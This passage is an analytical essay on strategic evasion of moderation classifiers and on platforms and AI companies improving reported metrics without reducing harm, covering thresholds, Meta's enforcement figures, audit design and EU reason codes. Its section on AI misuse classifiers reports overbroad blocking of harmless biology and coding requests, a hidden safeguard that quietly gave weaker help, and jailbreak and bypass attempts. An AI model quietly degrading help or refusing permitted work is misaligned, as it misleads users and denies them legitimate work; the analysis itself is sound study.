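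The burden is also uneven. Suppose a harmless author writing in a second language needs 40 units of effort per unit of score reduction, twice the usual amount. With the threshold at 0.85, this author can lower a score by only 0.025 and loses any post that starts between 0.875 and 0.90. A fluent writer with the same score rewrites the post and keeps it. Groups whose ordinary speech gets inflated scores, as African-American English did from Perspective, also have to lower their scores by more. Milli and colleagues prove that the burden can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrate both effects with FICO credit scores.

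The model probably overestimates how well harmless posters would fare, because it assumes that they know the rule and respond perfectly. Most people don't think about a classifier before they post, and they learn of it when one of their posts disappears. A person who sells drugs online every day has far more reason to study the rule. In practice, a cut to 0.85 might lead harmful authors to rewrite their posts while many of the 1,485 harmless posts are removed.

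### Cosmetic change and real improvement

In Hardt and colleagues' game, the original input determines the correct label, so any change that alters the verdict can only mislead. That assumption fits people who buy books they never read to raise a score, but not a borrower who pays off a debt and becomes more likely to repay the next one, or an angry poster who deletes a victim's home address before publishing. Their scores improve because the risk of harm has fallen. An enforcer who treats these changes as gaming will tighten the rule against people who are doing what it was meant to encourage.

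If a post's score drops from 0.93 to 0.88, the score alone can't show whether the user removed the threat or only the word that revealed it. Someone has to read both versions to find out. The choice of features also affects whether people improve their behavior or only their scores. If a lender rewards low debt, applicants who try to raise their scores also become safer borrowers, whereas rewarding a certain number of credit lines mostly leads applicants to open more of them. Milli and colleagues give the example of a social network that ranks pages. Likes may predict quality well in old data, but they are so easy to inflate that a rule designed for strategic users should give them little weight.

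### When removals fall and harm doesn't

At a threshold of 0.90, the platform in the running example removes 8,980 posts a day, 7,000 of them harmful. Suppose the people who wrote half of those 7,000 posts reword them so that they score below 0.90 but do the same damage. The platform now removes 5,480 posts, of which 3,500 are harmful and the same 1,980 are harmless. Harmful posts left up have risen from 3,000 to 6,500, while removals have fallen by 39%. The fall in removals looks like progress, especially to a platform that has its own reasons to publish good news.

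Inspecting the removed posts wouldn't expose the problem, because precision would fall about as far, from 78% to 64%, if abuse had really halved.

| Posts per day | Before | Half the caught posts reworded | Abuse really halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts made | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful posts removed | 7,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,980 | 1,980 | 1,990 |
| All removals | 8,980 | 5,480 | 5,490 |
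| Precision | 78% | 64% | 64% |
| Harmful posts left up | 3,000 | 6,500 | 1,500 |

The last two columns are almost identical in everything the platform can learn from its removals, but the number of harmful posts left up each day differs by 5,000. A random sample of the posts left up would reveal the difference.

*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, reports that people quickly adapted to early word and image classifiers by using altered spellings and coded language that changed from week to week. The teams came to rely more on behaviour, such as the speed and pattern of resharing, and a misinformation classifier might barely use a post's content. The essay reports that behavioural signals were far more reliable, though it gives no measurements. It also says AI companies can't simply copy this approach, because most chatbot conversations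 involve one person and one model. There is no resharing to watch, so the provider has to depend much more on the content itself.

People can also manipulate the score of somebody else's post. Where user reports count towards a decision, a group can report the harmless posts of someone they dislike in bulk. Suppose a platform hides any post with 50 reports until a moderator has reviewed it. Fifty people spending ten seconds each, about eight minutes in total, can then hide a post for as long as it waits in the queue. If a hurried moderator upholds the removal, the post may become a "violating" example in the next training set. A platform could discount sudden bursts of reports, but a video of a real killing also produces a burst. The reporters' past accuracy would help distinguish malicious reports from genuine ones. Only the platform holds those records, so outsiders can't easily judge how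 often false reporting succeeds.

### Misuse classifiers at AI companies

AI companies expect people to disguise harmful requests, and some set their classifiers accordingly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though the company knows they are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only this margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. The idea is the same as announcing 0.85 to catch what starts at 0.90, and much of the burden again falls on harmless users.

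That burden varies a great deal by subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier account of Anthropic's method, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same resistance to attack, so part of the burden comes from the classifier's limited ability and could shrink.

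Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a larger safety margin than for any earlier model. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When they flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was notified. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes with harmless requests. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate.

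An average over all sessions also doesn't show who gets blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later acknowledged that the model had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. A biology student could therefore trigger a fallback in nearly every session with little effect on the average. SC Media reported that the safeguards also blocked or rerouted cybersecurity-related tasks, and Anthropic noted that many users had complained that the safeguards were "overly broad". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicted that the company would work on reducing false alarms without giving up its aggressive overall approach. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the system also refused or rerouted prompts from independent evaluators, some of whom withheld their proprietary prompts because Anthropic would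 keep them for 30 days.

The caution did make the model harder to misuse. At launch, Anthropic reported that testers in an external bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model, after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July with a retrained classifier. The new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities,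 so the change gave programmers more false alarms while blocking something people could already do with other models. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and the next one people try may be different.

In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its restrictions on biology. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions, but it published no miss rate. The drop is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the fall in removals on the imaginary platform. Since the original filter blocked nearly everything in biology, most of the requests that no longer trigger a fallback were very likely harmless, but the 85% figure would be the same if some were dangerous.

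Outside tests show why both missed harms and mistaken refusals need measuring. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models 100 sequences standing in for toxins and 100 harmless ones to screen. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Haiku would rank best if only refusals of harmless sequences counted. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research prompts, guards against such a misleading ranking by including 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven of its 19 models refused those only 9% to 73% of the time, so a low refusal rate on the other prompts could reflect poor detection.

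For Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic again chose a wide margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) nevertheless reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. False positives fell partly because the classifiers now let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. They still block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more.

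The system card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, a harmless vaccine researcher whose virology question goes to a weaker model isn't a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block dual-use virology. A published false-positive rate based on this definition will therefore understate how many harmless people the safeguards obstruct.

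### What each defence costs

Operators can keep the threshold secret to stop people from aiming just below it. *SIRF* (2026), a paper on an industrial risk-control system, withholds its exact thresholds, absolute volumes and confidence intervals, citing compliance. Readers learn that the system automatically escalates about 10% of the cases an earlier model flags, but they can't check how close any user came to the threshold. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but they consider it a weak defence because details leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Secrecy is also least effective against the people who try hardest to get around the classifier, and it leaves an occasional user who loses a post with no idea what to change.

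Anthropic briefly hid a safeguard from users. When Fable 5 detected certain requests about developing frontier AI models, it gave less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, the company reversed the policy within days, and Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and return a reason to developers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust to probing, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". Even if the hidden filter made few mistakes, affected users couldn't have reported them, so the company would have lost one way of finding them.

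A company can disclose what its classifiers block without disclosing the score at which they act. Anthropic, for example, has published long lists of the cyber tasks its classifiers should block or allow, from ransomware to debugging, but not the cut-off scores. Harmless users can learn from the lists what to expect, and attackers learn less than they would from a published cut-off.

Another approach is to rely on signals that are hard to fake. If lowering a score took 100 units of effort per point instead of 20, only posts scoring between 0.90 and 0.91 would escape a threshold of 0.90. Hardt and colleagues mention spam that links to malware, where removing the link defeats the purpose of the message. In cybersecurity, the signal that matters is often who is asking and with what authorisation, but anyone can type an assurance. Anthropic's system card notes that Mythos 5.1, the same model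 as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The company's verification programmes require better evidence and give approved professionals more permissive safeguards. The main objection is that a signal that is hard to fake is often hard to supply honestly, which is another form of the burden Milli and colleagues describe. Independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them may find it hardest.

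A provider can also charge for attempts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* explains that the company bills for some requests blocked before any answer, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier model development, where the company says its false-positive rates are lowest. Harmless users whose requests are wrongly blocked in those areas still pay. The same page suggests that editing an earlier message before retrying often helps, so Anthropic itself advises wrongly blocked users to rewrite.

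Frequent retraining lets the enforcer respond to disguises that people actually use, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. The enforcer can also anticipate some disguises. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers on attacks generated by automated red-teamers, programs that search for ways past the safeguards. The main objection to frequent retraining is that each new version sets off another round of adaptation, and nothing guarantees that the rounds will end. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies how hard it is to compute a stable point, where the classifier is still the best choice for the behaviour it has produced. The problem is less orderly on a real platform, since new slang can lower a post's score with almost no effort once other people understand it. Each retraining also shifts the scores of people who haven't changed their behaviour.

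Random checks make evasion less rewarding. Suppose moderators review a randomly chosen 20% of the posts scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 and remove the harmful ones. Moving a harmful post below a 0.90 threshold is then worth 0.8 to its author instead of 1, so authors who start above 0.94 stop trying, and a fifth of those who still move their posts are caught. Authors whose posts are harmless lose nothing if the moderators judge correctly. The objection is that the checks add about 800 reviews a day, before counting the posts that have moved into that range.

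The platform could instead randomise the removals. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the two-move game to published rules that give each score a probability instead of a fixed verdict. Suppose the chance of removal rises steadily from zero at 0.85 to certainty at 0.90. Lowering a score by 0.01 within that range cuts the chance of removal by 0.2, which is worth exactly the effort it takes, so nobody gains by rewriting. The platform still removes everything at 0.90 or above, along with half the posts in the range, about 740 harmless ones and 250 harmful ones. People with harmless posts lose as much in total as they did by rewriting under the fixed threshold of 0.85, and the platform catches 250 more harmful posts. But two people with identical posts can now get opposite results, with only chance to explain the difference. Anyone who can post the same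 thing again also gets another chance.

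## How organisations improve the reported number without reducing harm

Platforms have reason to want good enforcement figures because regulators, advertisers and journalists judge them by the statistics they publish, and managers may set targets for the same numbers. Just as users rewrite posts to get under a threshold, a company can change what it counts, or what outsiders see, and improve a statistic while the harm stays the same, sometimes without anyone intending it.

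### Removals, proactive rate, appeals and speed

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives five figures for each policy area: prevalence, the amount of content Meta acted on, the share of that content Meta found before users reported it, the amount users appealed and the amount Meta restored. Only prevalence includes harmful posts that nobody found.

A removal count is the number of items a platform took down in a given period. It rises when moderation improves, but also when a spammer posts 100,000 copies of one advert and a simple filter catches them all. In the running example, that would raise daily removals from 8,980 to nearly 109,000, while the 3,000 harmful posts that the classifier misses stayed up. A change in accounting can also raise the count. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) attributes an increase in fake-account removals in the second quarter of 2023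 to a new accounting period, which the company adopted to match the European Union's six-month window for appeals.

The proactive rate measures what share of the content a platform acts on was found before any user reported it. Suppose the classifier finds and removes 7,000 of 10,000 harmful posts, and moderators remove another 100 after users report them. Ignoring harmless posts removed by mistake, the proactive rate is 7,000 out of 7,100, or 98.6%, yet 2,900 harmful posts remain. If the platform then hides the report button three menus deep and user reports lead to only 10 removals, the rate rises to 99.9%, but 2,990 harmful posts remain.

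Meta acknowledges in *Proactive rate* (2023) that its proactive rate leaves out violations it never detected, and that a spam attack using a single malicious link could push the rate up even if detection hadn't improved. For hate speech, the rate rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95% in 2020, according to Meta's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). The rise is good evidence that Meta came to depend less on user reports, but the figure is easily mistaken for the share of all hate speech that Meta catches. Meta complained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the metric was "being misconstrued". In 2023 the rate went up for several kinds of violation because Meta stopped treating a user's report of a post as a report of the comments below it.

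The appeal overturn rate is the share of appealed removals that the platform reverses. A falling rate suggests fewer wrongful removals, but reviewers can also lower it by upholding more wrongful removals. Suppose users appeal the removal of 400 harmless posts and 600 harmful ones each day. Careful reviewers restore the 400 harmless posts, a rate of 40%. If hurried reviewers restore only 200, the rate falls to 20%, though the classifier makes as many mistakes as before. The rate also depends on what the platform counts as an appeal. When the pandemic left Meta short of reviewers, it let some users register disagreement with a decision. From early 2020 to early 2022, it left those complaints out of its appeal figures, reasoning that they carried no right to a review.

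Speed usually means the time from a report to a decision, which is how the social app Jodel defines its resolution time. If 60 of 100 reports concern obvious spam and 40 concern threats, a team can deal with the spam in an hour, leave the threats for a week, and still have a median time under an hour. Keller (2024) writes in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* that moderators under time pressure may also favour rules they can enforce with one click over rules that take several. People in the industry told Keller, a former Google lawyer, that they expect regulators to focus on turnaround time because it is easy to quantify and sounds neutral.

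### Meta's figures since January 2025

Meta's new approach in January 2025 changed most of these numbers at once. The company kept searching for the most serious violations itself but began to rely more on user reports for lesser ones. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds for others. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong.

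Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows in its first results that mistakes in the United States halved, while removals, the proactive rate, appeals and restorations all fell across a range of policy areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018, and that its spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in a single quarter. Meta appears to have got worse if we measure progress by removals and the proactive rate, and better if we count mistakes, but neither approach establishes whether users encountered more harm.

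Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that US mistakes fell by more than 75%. A platform can get a similar result just by raising the removal threshold. In the running example, raising it from 0.90 to 0.97 cuts wrongful removals by 75% but leaves 2,000 more harmful posts up each day.

Meta began publishing global precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which reported more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026, the averages were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The company also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, a figure that is small partly because the denominator includes all posts.

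The raw number of mistakes has a different weakness. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that it rises with the amount of content acted on even when precision is stable, so it must also fall when a platform removes less. Social Media Today raised this objection to Meta's announcement, and Meta's figures suggest that the objection has some merit. If one or two in ten removals were wrong in December 2024 and about one in ten in the third quarter of 2025, better precision could have cut mistakes by at most about half. The rest of a 75% cut in mistakes would have to come from removing less. The comparison is rough because the 75% covers only the United States, the precision figures are global, and the December estimate leaves out large spam attacks.

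Prevalence is the reported measure closest to harm, since Meta estimates it from samples of what people view. The company reported little change in prevalence for most kinds of violation, which counts against the idea that higher thresholds let through much more abuse. However, prevalence only measures violations of the current rules. Engadget notes that Meta had rewritten its hate speech policies to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, and posts that the new rules permit no longer count towards prevalence.

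The reported prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled. The table combines the reports above with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
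| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new workflows, which affect how staff label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Each explanation may be right, but the labelling changed partway through, so a reader can't tell how much of the rise reflects more violence on people's screens. The change made Meta's figures look worse, so it was probably not an attempt to game them. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, which further complicates comparison with earlier years.

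### Cleaning up what the regulator searches for

Scam advertisements provide better evidence that a company deliberately tried to improve its results on a regulator's test. In 2024 Japanese officials were checking for scams by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints a Reuters investigation of internal documents, which Carrier Management (2025) had published in December. According to the documents, Meta's employees worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found from both the library and the platforms.

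Meta's staff called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, and wrote about making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". In one week they found fewer than 100 scam ads, with none on the last four days. A Japanese legislator told the press that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not impose the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared, and the company added the method to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

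Meta disputes that this was misleading. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The deletions removed real scams, but they also made the searches unreliable evidence about the scam ads that remained. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 200 of them. Deleting those 200 cuts the total by only 2%, but the same searches then find none.

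A country's figures can also improve because the harm has moved elsewhere. Taiwan's government reported that stricter rules, including identity checks on advertisers, had reduced investment scam ads by 96%. Meta found in internal analyses that when the checks blocked an ad in Taiwan, its algorithms showed the ad more often to users in other markets. According to one document, the harm would move along with the revenue.

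### Giving every version of a post its highest score

A platform that recommends content can improve an audit result without deleting anything, because it chooses which version of a post people see. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) analyse this as a game in which an auditor publishes a scoring method and a budget, and the platform then decides what to recommend. The platform passes if the audit metric M, the average score of everything it recommends, is within the budget. H is the share of recommendations that are harmful.

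The auditor starts by grouping variants that mean the same thing. To do this, the auditor lists which changes count as superficial, such as a new spelling, caption or paraphrase, and which features must stay fixed, such as the group under attack. The auditor then runs a validation study to check whether pairs of variants are equivalent, and links those that pass. Variants linked directly or through other variants form a semantic class. Burnat and Davidson give the example of four sentences from HateCheck, a public test set for hate speech detectors, in which the speaker hates, despises, detests or absolutely loathes women.

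If the auditor scores each variant separately, the platform can game the metric, M, whenever two variants in a harmful class have different scores. The proof is little more than a comparison of two such variants. Suppose the original version scores 0.95 and a reworded version scores 0.15. A platform that recommends only the original gets an M of 0.95, and one that recommends only the rewording gets 0.15, although the harm, H, is 1 in both cases.

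Burnat and Davidson's remedy, the semantic envelope, gives every variant the highest score in its class. Both versions now score 0.95, so switching between them gains nothing. Burnat and Davidson also prove that this is the smallest correction that gives all variants in a class the same score without lowering any variant's original score, since any such correction must raise them all to at least the highest score in the class.

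The envelope also puts a ceiling on harm. Let α be the lowest envelope score of any harmful class. A share H of the recommendations then scores at least α each, so M is at least αH, and H is at most M/α. This assumes that the auditor has labelled every variant's harm correctly. Let η be an upper limit on the share of recommendations that could go to wrongly labelled variants. In the worst case all of those are harmful, so the bound on true harm, H*, is:

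H* ≤ M/α + η

In the main case study, the platform chooses among four harmless items and three harmful classes, each with an original and a reworded version. The reworded versions score 0.10 to 0.15, and the platform earns slightly more from them than from the originals. It picks the most profitable mix that the budget allows.

| Audit budget | True harm with separate scores | True harm with the envelope |
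|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 1.000 | 0.012 |
| 0.20 | 1.000 | 0.074 |

With separate scores, the platform recommends only harmful items and still passes the strictest of these audits, because one of the reworded items scores only 0.10. With the envelope and a budget of 0.20, the most profitable mix combines a harmless item scoring 0.14 with a harmful one scoring 0.95. The harmful share p satisfies 0.14(1 − p) + 0.95p = 0.20, so it is about 0.074. The guaranteed ceiling is looser, at 0.20/0.85 or about 0.24, because it ignores the budget that harmless items use and assumes the lowest-scoring harmful class. Giving each variant its class's average score would also stop the switching, but true harm would reach 0.146 at the same budget.

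### What the guarantee depends on

These figures are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson put low-scoring harmful variants into the example, so a true harm of 1.000 follows almost automatically. In 500 randomly generated catalogues with a similar structure, harm averaged 1.00 with separate scores and 0.116 with the envelope. When they took the classes from HateCheck but still invented the scores, the gap was smaller, with harm at 0.472 for separate scores and 0.172 for the envelope. They don't present this as evidence about a real platform. The inequality holds whatever the platform earns from each item, so its practical value depends on whether an auditor can find honest values for α and η.

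Someone also has to decide which variants are equivalent. If an auditor puts an insult and a news report quoting it in the same class, the report gets the insult's score, and the platform may have to show less of the news to stay within budget. Splitting variants that belong together weakens the guarantee. In a small test, Burnat and Davidson raised the standard for equivalence, which split one harmful pair and lowered α from 0.85 to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, this raises the ceiling from 0.24 to 2, which rules out nothing because a share can't exceed 1.

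A single poorly detected class has the same effect. If the classifier scores every version of a harmful class at 0.05 or lower, then α is 0.05 and the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is 4. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a class separately as uncertified until the classifier improves. Even the new slang in the earlier example, which scored about 0.3, would by itself put the ceiling at 0.67.

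An auditor can't derive η from an average agreement rate, for example by turning agreement of 0.82 into an η of 0.18, because the platform can concentrate on the mislabelled variants. Suppose the auditor labels 99 variants out of 100 correctly, and the hundredth is a threat labelled harmless. Average accuracy is 99%, but a platform that recommends only the hundredth variant shows its users only threats.

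A valid η needs an error limit for every variant. If that limit is 0.18 and α is 0.90, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is about 0.40. Burnat and Davidson suggest at least three judgements per variant, or about an hour of work for a class of 20 variants. That minimum looks too low, because even three unanimous judgements cannot support an error limit below 0.63 at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.18 would take 16 unanimous judgements per variant.

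The envelope also covers only the variants on the published list, and users keep inventing new disguises. It wouldn't have helped the Japanese officials either, because Meta's staff changed which ads the searches returned, not how anyone scored them.

### What regulators ask platforms to measure

Burnat and Davidson wrote partly about a 2025 consultation in which Ofcom proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommender systems. The consultation named gaming as a major risk, but it meant gaming by users. The main recommendations in Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, are actions rather than target figures. They include removing illegal content from children's recommender feeds, matching uploads against known terrorist and child abuse material, and detecting previously unidentified abuse images. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using detection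 technology for more kinds of harm.

Checking that a platform has installed a tool is easier than checking that harm has fallen, but the tool may work badly. techUK, a trade association, reports that many of the risk assessments Ofcom reviewed in 2025 gave little detail on how providers test whether their moderation works. Ofcom planned to audit moderation more in 2026, including whether services remove illegal content effectively. It has also been preparing advice on minimum accuracy standards for technology that detects terrorism and child sexual exploitation content.

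The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and the largest must also undergo annual audits. Facebook's August 2025 report under the Act (Meta, 2025) lists 1,965 orders from national authorities to act against illegal content, including 407 about fraud and scams and 391 about hateful conduct. Meta also reports how many complaints from users and officially recognised "trusted flaggers" led to removals or restrictions. These figures describe how a platform handles the complaints it receives, but do not estimate how much harm its users encounter. Burnat and Davidson interpret the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as making safety evaluation a practical matter of compliance too.

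Keller argues that such laws turn moderation into a compliance function, in which easily measured goals displace others. An auditor told her he would ask what process had produced a platform's speech rule and what data justified it, but not whether the rule was right. A moderator at a smaller platform complained that her team spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe". These are a few conversations from 2024, so they can't show how common the problem is. Keller also accepts much of the case for measurement, since without it outsiders have to trust a platform's assessment of itself.

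She also warns that platforms that go beyond what the law requires on speech delete lawful posts, whereas a company that is overcautious about privacy or tax law may lose a little money. If the platform in the running example lowered its threshold to 0.80 to impress a regulator, it could report 3,970 more removals a day, but about three-quarters of the additional posts removed would be harmless.

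## When the reason code does not give the reason

Regulators ask companies for reasons as well as statistics. Platforms in the European Union and lenders in the United States usually answer with a standard code, which can be accurate but omit what the reader wanted to know.

### Rule, feature and harm

The code "violence" on the still from the war film identifies the rule that the image broke, but not the feature that raised its score, perhaps the smoke, or any harm to someone who saw it. The code may be enough for a user who wants to argue that the rule doesn't cover films. A user who wants to know why this frame came down and a similar one stayed up needs to know which feature raised the score, and a regulator who wants to know whether people are safer needs information about harm.

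Lenders' codes, by contrast, identify features such as "length of employment." The applicant has broken no rule, and the harm, a loss on the loan, may never happen.

Even a code meant to identify the broken rule can give almost no information. Suppose a moderator removes an advert for fake pills that uses a stolen logo. "Unsafe products", "scams", "intellectual property" and "breach of our terms" are all accurate. If the moderator picks the wrong specific code, the user has grounds for an appeal and a journalist has a story. "Breach of our terms" can't be wrong, because everything the platform removes under its own rules breaches its terms, and software can fill it in without looking at the advert. When the form requires a code, several codes fit and nobody compares the code with the post, the vaguest accurate code takes the least effort and carries the least risk. The records then look complete,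 but they don't show why any particular post was removed.

Platforms also have a legitimate reason to use vague codes, because wrongly citing a serious offence can harm the account holder. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) cites a report in which X, formerly Twitter, counted about 60,000 account violations for child sexual exploitation over 54 days in 2023. If 1% of those codes were mistaken, about 600 account holders were wrongly accused of a serious crime. A vague code would have spared them the accusation but made the mistake harder to contest.

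### What the Digital Services Act asks for

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a "statement of reasons" whenever a platform restricts a user's content or account. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and how to contest the decision. It must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", which the Act doesn't define further. Article 24(5) requires platforms to send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. By January 2024 the database held 2.8 billion records.

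The database doesn't include the posts, so outsiders have to rely on the fields that platforms fill in. Two of the current 35 fields matter most here. The "decision ground" records whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's terms. The "category" is one choice from a list of 17, of which 14 name a type of illegal or harmful content, such as scams or self-harm. The other three are for whatever doesn't fit those types, and include a catch-all for any other violation of the provider's terms. Platforms can add more specific labels, but don't have to.

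People often confuse the two main fields, the ground and the category. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and found that 99.8% cited the platform's terms as the ground and 0.2% cited illegality. A later paper on the database, *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026), treats the 99.8% as the share of statements in the catch-all category. The original data don't support that much stronger claim, because a platform can cite its terms as the ground and still choose "scams" as the category.

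The 99.8% does show how strongly platforms prefer citing their own rules to citing the law. In nearly 8% of its statements about breaches of terms, Amazon named a German law on packaging or electronic equipment as the rule the seller had broken. Those sellers may well have breached Amazon's terms too, since a marketplace can require sellers to obey the law. But a reader who counts "illegal content" in the database will miss these cases.

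### What the early audits found

The free-text fields often failed to make up for coarse codes. Kaushal and colleagues found that every Facebook statement about a breach of terms gave the same ground, section 3.2 of the terms of service. To describe the facts, Facebook and Instagram each used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts, both saying that something had been "determined to violate terms of use". Google Shopping, which filed more than half of all the statements, used one template for the facts in 99.5% of them. AliExpress gave more detail, telling one seller, for example, that a product resembled a particular brand's logo closely enough to confuse buyers, but it wrote most of its explanations in Chinese.

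Trujillo and colleagues studied all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. Platforms then chose from 14 categories, including a generic one, "scope of platform service", which covered age limits, language and geographical requirements, banned goods, and nudity. A platform that removed a sexual image could therefore file it under "pornography or sexualized content" or under "scope of platform service". If two platforms used different codes, they might have removed different material or labelled the same material differently, and readers can't tell which from the database.

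The optional keywords didn't make the reasons clear. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its statements, and every one was "other". It said it hadn't finished mapping its policies to the list. X reported that 99.8% of its statements concerned synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, and that it had used no automation. But in its transparency report for a partly overlapping period, X attributed 74% of account actions to automated means.

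In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) checked whether reporting had improved by 2024. They compared the first and last 100 days of a period ending in October 2024. Across the same eight platforms, the average share of statements under "scope of platform service" barely changed, from 42.68% to 41.04%. But YouTube and Snapchat used this generic category much less than before, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more.

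### An election in the codes

Tessa and colleagues also used the database to check whether platforms changed their moderation around the June 2024 European Parliament elections, which is the kind of question the database was built to answer. Platforms had told regulators that they were taking special measures against election risks. The researchers searched 1.58 billion statements from March to October and found no meaningful shift in the number or speed of moderation actions.

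That could mean that the platforms changed little, that their measures didn't produce extra removals, or that the codes were too vague to reveal them. The researchers examined eight unusual spikes. In one, TikTok suspended many accounts on 10 May for breaking its community guidelines, but the statements were too general to show whether the suspensions were related to the election. Facebook's account restrictions spiked on 29 September, but their codes were the same as on any other day.

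LinkedIn's spike on 11 September came from a large number of comments that the company had removed and filed under "negative effects on civic discourse or elections". The comments were several weeks old, and people had made almost all of the decisions to remove them. That code was specific enough for the researchers to link the spike to the election with some confidence, but they had to guess about most of the other spikes.

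### Are platforms evading, or is the form badly designed?

The platforms may not be to blame for what these audits found. Ranucci and colleagues published an alternative explanation in October 2026, after comparing the database's 17 categories with the platforms' own rules. They gave GPT-4.1 passages from 447 policy documents, covering 31 large services, and asked which categories each passage matched. Of the model's 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) went to the catch-all. Intellectual property came second with 753. The catch-all was also the only category the model found in the terms of all 31 services.

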